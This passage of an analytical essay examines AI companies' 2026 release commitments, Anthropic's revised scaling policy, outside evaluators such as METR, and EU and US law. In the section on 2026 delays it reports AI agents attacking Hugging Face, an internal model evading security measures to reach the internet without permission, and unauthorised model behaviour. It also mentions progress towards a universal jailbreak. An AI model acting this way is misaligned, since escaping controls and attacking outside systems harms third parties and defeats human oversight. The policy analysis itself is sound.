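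The need for resilience is a strong reason to build these defences, but it only weakly supports publishing a dangerous model before they exist. RAND recommends combining them with restricted access because no single safeguard can be relied on. OpenAI similarly argues in its 2026 biodefence action plan that societies' resilience must grow faster than the risk from AI.

Restricting access can at least give defenders more time. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, has called the period between the first appearance of a dangerous ability and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". Trusted access is one way to use that period, because defenders can work with the ability before attackers can download a model that has it. The UK is setting up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of government funding and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, partly to speed up work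 on vaccines. How much the lab can do in time depends on how long open models take to catch up.

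## Whether the conditions bind the developer

A company that writes its own conditions for release can rewrite them. In 2023, Anthropic promised to delay a release, or pause training larger models, if its safety measures fell behind what its models could do. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described this as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

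GovAI points out that the first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe and Anthropic's own AI could help to stop it. The second version widened this exception to cover any developer that was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic's promise to keep its restrictions therefore depended on what competitors did, although many readers took it as binding and Anthropic did not correct them.

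In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the promise. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) lists, for each capability threshold, the protections Anthropic plans to provide whatever its competitors do. It separately lists recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. Anthropic kept all its existing protections, but stronger security against theft by states, which it had planned to require of itself at higher capability levels, is now only a recommendation.

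### When Anthropic still promises to delay

An appendix to the July 2026 version lists what Anthropic will do in three situations that depend on its competitors. In that appendix, a "highly capable" model is one that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | Promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will very soon have, a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one | It will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and release as needed until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
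| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make such an argument | It will match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and will delay as needed until it can |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better protection, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | It will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay |

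Neither promise to delay covers a model just because it could help people make weapons. A model that crossed CB-2 and could replace a leading weapons specialist would count as highly capable only if it could also automate AI research. Anthropic promises to keep its ASL-3 protections for such models, but GovAI notes that the policy leaves unclear whether the company would pause if it could not keep them.

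The promises also don't cover what may be the most likely situation, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic would then lack the clear lead that the first promise requires, and the second would not apply because not every competitor could make the argument. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which defends the company's general approach to competition, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) says that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). If so, Anthropic will seldom have clear evidence that nobody else is about to catch up.

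Since April 2026, the policy has also stated that Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. This leaves the company free to be more careful than its promises require, but it is not a commitment that outsiders could hold the company to.

According to GovAI, Anthropic used to start from strong protections, which it could lower if competitors were careless. It now starts from weaker ones and raises them if competitors are careful or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic says it will often know little about its competitors, and in those cases it can now go ahead where the old rule required it to wait.

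### The argument against pausing alone

Anthropic's main reason for the change is that no single developer can make the industry safe. The argument depends on three premises:

1. The total risk depends on what all the leading developers do, so lowering one company's share does not necessarily lower the total.
2. If one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research and benefit the public.
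3. These losses can outweigh the risk that the pause removes.

If all three are true, a promise to pause regardless of what others do could make the world less safe.

The first premise is hard to dispute, since an attacker needs only one model. Whether the others hold depends on the case. In the earlier invented example, an attempt succeeds 0.10% of the time without a model, 0.14% with a well-guarded model and 0.30% with a badly guarded one. If 100 groups make an attempt each year, half using each model, and each success kills 10,000 people, the well-guarded model adds 200 expected deaths a year and the badly guarded one adds 1,000.

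If the careful company withdraws its model and all 50 of its attackers switch to the other one, the total rises from 1,200 to 2,000. If none switch and they carry on without a model, it falls to 1,000. The pause does harm if more than one in five, or ten of the 50, switch.

This supports Anthropic less than it seems to, because attackers who could use either model would probably have chosen the badly guarded one already. Withdrawing the better-guarded model would then move few of them to the other. A lone pause by a careful company may therefore change total misuse only slightly in either direction, so the case against pausing has to rest on the loss of research and influence.

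The argument fails when the careful company's model is well ahead of its competitors' models. Attackers then have no equally dangerous model to switch to, so a delay removes the danger until a competitor catches up. Anthropic accepts this for models that automate AI research, which is why it promises to delay if it has a clear lead. It doesn't explain why it makes no such promise for models that could help build weapons.

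Anthropic says that the situation it fears, in which pausing alone would make the world less safe, has not yet arisen. It changed its policy because it thought the situation was likely enough to prepare for.

Amodei's essay explains what a company might lose by falling behind. He calls his strategy a "Race to the Top", in which one company's good practices put pressure on the rest. For example, he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and says that after a few of these conversations those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He acknowledges that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replies that a company can put the same pressure on others from second place, and that a race towards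 safety practices he considers inadequate is a poor reason to join a race towards superhuman AI.

### Critics of the change

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who wrote GovAI's analysis, at first reacted badly to the new policy but came to see it more favourably. Their main worry was that Anthropic had become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Under the old promise, releasing a dangerous model without adequate protections would have damaged Anthropic's reputation and perhaps led regulators to act. A pause would also have shown governments that the company took its own warnings seriously. They think that describing the risk as unacceptable in a Risk Report and then justifying the release would not have the same effect.

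Some people who relied on Anthropic's promise now trust the company less, and GovAI thinks Anthropic can win back that trust only by keeping its new promises. Companies that modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's could also treat the change as permission to weaken theirs, without adopting the public reporting meant to compensate for it.

Making delay depend on competitors is also a problem because the company that wants to release a model judges how close they are. If Anthropic believed a competitor was three months behind, it would be free of its first promise. Outsiders could not easily check that belief, since the evidence would include confidential facts about both companies. Anthropic says it will use its best judgement. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve some decisions that rest on competitors' risks, but that rule does not clearly cover a finding that the company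 has no significant lead.

The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason to avoid finding that a model had crossed a higher threshold, since that finding could have forced an expensive pause. GovAI thinks Anthropic could have used the policy's exception instead of pausing, which would have tempted it to claim that its own models added little danger. GovAI prefers an openly weaker promise to a strong one that the company would not keep.

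The argument for conditional promises would be right if Anthropic had to choose between unconditional ones and its place in the race, but it could have kept more unconditional promises and stayed in the race. GovAI suggests committing to a minimum number of staff for Anthropic's safety goals, or to board approval before it releases a model above a certain level of capability. GovAI also argues that a company which believes only collective action will work should campaign harder for regulation.

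Amodei's November essay partly answers that last criticism by proposing a law. He still calls stopping development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. thezvi objects that Amodei does not explain how the company would find out. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included every relevant country and company, since the answer would show how much of his opposition depends on competition.

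### What the companies delayed in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back work in 2026, sometimes at considerable cost, but mostly for reasons other than failed safeguards against human misuse. Neither side's argument fully describes this behaviour.

| Start | What the company held back | For how long | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI's internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements | Until the work met them; public release began on 3 September | OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical cyber threshold |
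| August | OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and it wanted more evidence of alignment |
| September | OpenAI's training of its most powerful models | Open-ended when announced | An internal model had got round security measures and reached the internet without permission |
| September | OpenAI's release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved | Its researchers had raised concerns about unauthorised behaviour |
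| November | Anthropic's initial training of its next model | At least six weeks, to January | Anthropic wanted better security for its weights and better alignment |

The work on Astra in August is the clearest case of delay over misuse, because the Critical threshold concerns attacks that a person could carry out with the model. OpenAI's framework also required it to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. Of these cases, this one comes closest to showing a written condition working as intended. Even so, the delay mostly affected OpenAI's internal work, and the company began the public release less than four weeks after it first said that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical threshold.

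The September decisions had a different basis. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) attributes the delay in training to a model that evaded security safeguards. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* says OpenAI halted GPT-6.1 Astra because the company had to balance the model's ability against its unauthorised behaviour. As with the attack on Hugging Face, classifier guards would not have solved either problem.

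None of the delays in the table followed a red team getting dangerous help from a product despite its safeguards. The safeguards may have been good enough, or the companies may have fixed weaknesses quickly enough to avoid a delay. Either way, there is little evidence from 2026 about what a company would do if its red team were still succeeding a week before a planned launch.

Anthropic's delay was voluntary. Amodei said that no incident or suspected incident had caused it, and nothing in the company's policy appears to have required it. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, which carried a CNN report, says that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models and used the time to move technical staff to safety, security and alignment, and to set up computing systems that protect model weights better. Protecting the weights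 can also help prevent misuse, since a thief who had them could remove the model's refusals.

A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead, so the sacrifice could be real. It is also larger than it would have been a year earlier if Anthropic's models are now improving twice as fast as before, as METR estimated in November. At that rate, six weeks of progress equals about twelve weeks at the old pace. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, says Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

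Anthropic had first sold shares to the public on 19 November, and its share price rose by 15.9% on the day it announced the six-week delay. This is weak evidence against the idea that a company cannot afford to slow down by itself, because other news also moves prices and a six-week delay is much shorter than an indefinite pause.

Amodei also announced that after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research on improving later models. He presents this as a small first step towards a speed limit on AI systems that improve their successors. This restriction would not stop Anthropic from releasing the model during those 14 days.

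### Outsiders who can look inside

The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart test some models and safeguards before release, using access that the developer agrees to give. They can warn the company and publish some of what they find, but they cannot veto a release. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 even though the UK institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short test. That may have been reasonable, since partial progress is not a working jailbreak, but the decision was Anthropic's.

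Outside reviewers of Anthropic's Risk Reports usually become involved later. The July 2026 policy requires a full outside review only if a report covers a highly capable model and its public version omits too much for readers to judge its conclusions. Anthropic's officers or overseers decide whether a report meets these conditions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review, and it must approve the reviewers. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and should not depend entirely on companies like it for their income.

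In a compulsory review, Anthropic gives the reviewers a nearly complete report within a week of sending it to the board, and asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They can criticise the company's reasoning, omissions and conduct, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what to do with the models.

The reviews so far have been mostly voluntary trials. For its review of the February report, METR saw five passages withheld from the public, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR's *Updates* dates that review to 8 May, and its reviews of two sections of the August report to 20 October and 5 November. The last of these covered models that Anthropic had in July, and by the time it came out, the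 company had released Claude Opus 5.5. However, METR had evaluated Opus 5.5 before its release and published a summary on release day, so some outside testing does keep up with releases.

METR's reviews cover research automation, sabotage and misalignment but not weapons, which is a serious gap for catastrophic misuse. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, describes three tiers of outside evaluators, with METR alone in the top tier. SecureBio, which has the expertise in biology, is in the lowest tier, where evaluators do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Some secrecy about biological results is sensible, because a detailed account of a weakness could help an attacker. But a permission rule also lets the company withhold an embarrassing conclusion that wouldn't help anyone make a weapon.

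### A threshold that depends on a factor of two

METR's November review shows what outside access can add. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thinks it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

That threshold matters here because only highly capable models can trigger Anthropic's promises to delay or make an outside review compulsory. A model crosses it if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. A model also crosses it if AI progress at least doubles in speed, automation plausibly explains much of the change, and the trend seems likely to accelerate progress further. In Anthropic's example, a normal year's progress is equivalent to multiplying the effective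 scale of training by 9, so doubling the speed would mean multiplying it by 9², or 81, in a year.

The company said publicly in August that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which the company gave a central estimate just under two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. Using 1.97 instead of 2 in Anthropic's example would multiply the scale by about 76 instead of 81, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty. In November, METR estimated that progress was about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times.

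In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, read the evidence as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. If she is right, the promises in the appendix depend entirely on what Anthropic believes about its competitors. Anthropic publicly described its estimate as below two while telling its reviewers that it might be above two, which it did not have to do. Readers of the public version would have been more confident than the company was.

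Outsiders still cannot check much of METR's work. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was able to publish its main conclusions about risk and name the important kinds of evidence that were missing. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a reply from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepts that the omissions make METR's work harder to check but argues that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He promised a report on where the company stood relative to its own policy.

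His argument has some force, because a published recipe for faster progress could increase the danger METR was studying. It also shows why the reviewer's independence matters so much, since the public has to rely on the reviewer to judge evidence it cannot see.

### Evaluators with a desk in the building

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun work. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the team has six people, who have company computers, office space and access broadly similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

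These six can publish their findings without prior approval. Anthropic can ask them to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customers' data, legally privileged material and some details of how its models are built. If it does, METR can describe the kind of material removed and say whether it agrees. This arrangement is better than the one for the November assessment, which began earlier and from which Anthropic removed much more.

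Evaluators inside the company may also notice problems that a reviewer of a finished report would miss. For example, the contractor platforms ran without biological safeguards for eleven months. No report mentioned them as a risk, but someone with access to internal systems could have asked for a list of every route to the models and tested each one. It is uncertain whether METR's team will do this kind of work on misuse, since it mainly studies other subjects.

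Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators station inspectors in the largest banks. But a bank regulator can order a bank to change its practices, whereas METR can only publish its view and hope that customers, employees or governments respond. thezvi adds that the access has fallen short of what employees have, because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

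### What the law requires

European law comes closest to making release conditional on safety. The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, conduct and document adversarial testing, assess and reduce large-scale risks, and protect the models with adequate cybersecurity. The Act sets no minimum number of hours for red-teaming and does not specify which outputs a red team must be unable to get from the model.

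The Code of Practice for the EU AI Act, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, is more specific than the Act itself. Signatories must assess risks including those from cyberattacks and from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must set criteria for acceptable risk in advance and release a model only if it meets them. In most cases they must also use independent outside evaluators. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models by fining providers or requiring them to restrict or withdraw a model. The Commission could therefore stop a release in Europe, although the companies write the criteria they have to meet.

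California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they test for catastrophic risk, how they decide whether their safeguards are adequate and how they use outside evaluators. They must follow the framework, and must also publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation. The law sets no standard for red-teaming and does not forbid releasing a dangerous model. A company may also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

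New York's RAISE Act, as amended, largely follows the Californian approach and takes effect in January 2027. The amendments removed a prohibition on releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

Laws like these can turn a voluntary promise into a duty, but only if the promise is in the document the developer uses to comply. Anthropic complies with SB 53 through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, so a promise that appears only in its Responsible Scaling Policy, such as the promise to delay if it has a clear lead, is probably not enforceable under that law. thezvi sees the separate document as a warning about any legal duty to write risk reports, since a company could give regulators one account and keep a more serious one for itself.

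Amodei's proposed federal law would go further, requiring risk assessments, government or government-licensed testing, and evaluators inside the companies. It would also block companies from training or releasing models past certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. This restriction resembles Anthropic's 2023 promise but would apply to every American developer. It would largely remove the objection to pausing alone, at least within the United States, because a company that paused would not fall behind domestic competitors bound by the same rule.

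Congress had passed no such law by the end of November 2026, and its members were still arguing over whether federal rules should replace state rules. Amodei wants the federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through a lack of reasonable care, even if they have followed the rules. thezvi supports both positions but doubts that compulsory tests and audits would achieve much unless somebody specifies what happens when a model fails. Regulators would also face the problem Anthropic had with its own thresholds. They could block a model only after deciding that it had crossed a threshold, and the evidence might not settle whether it had.
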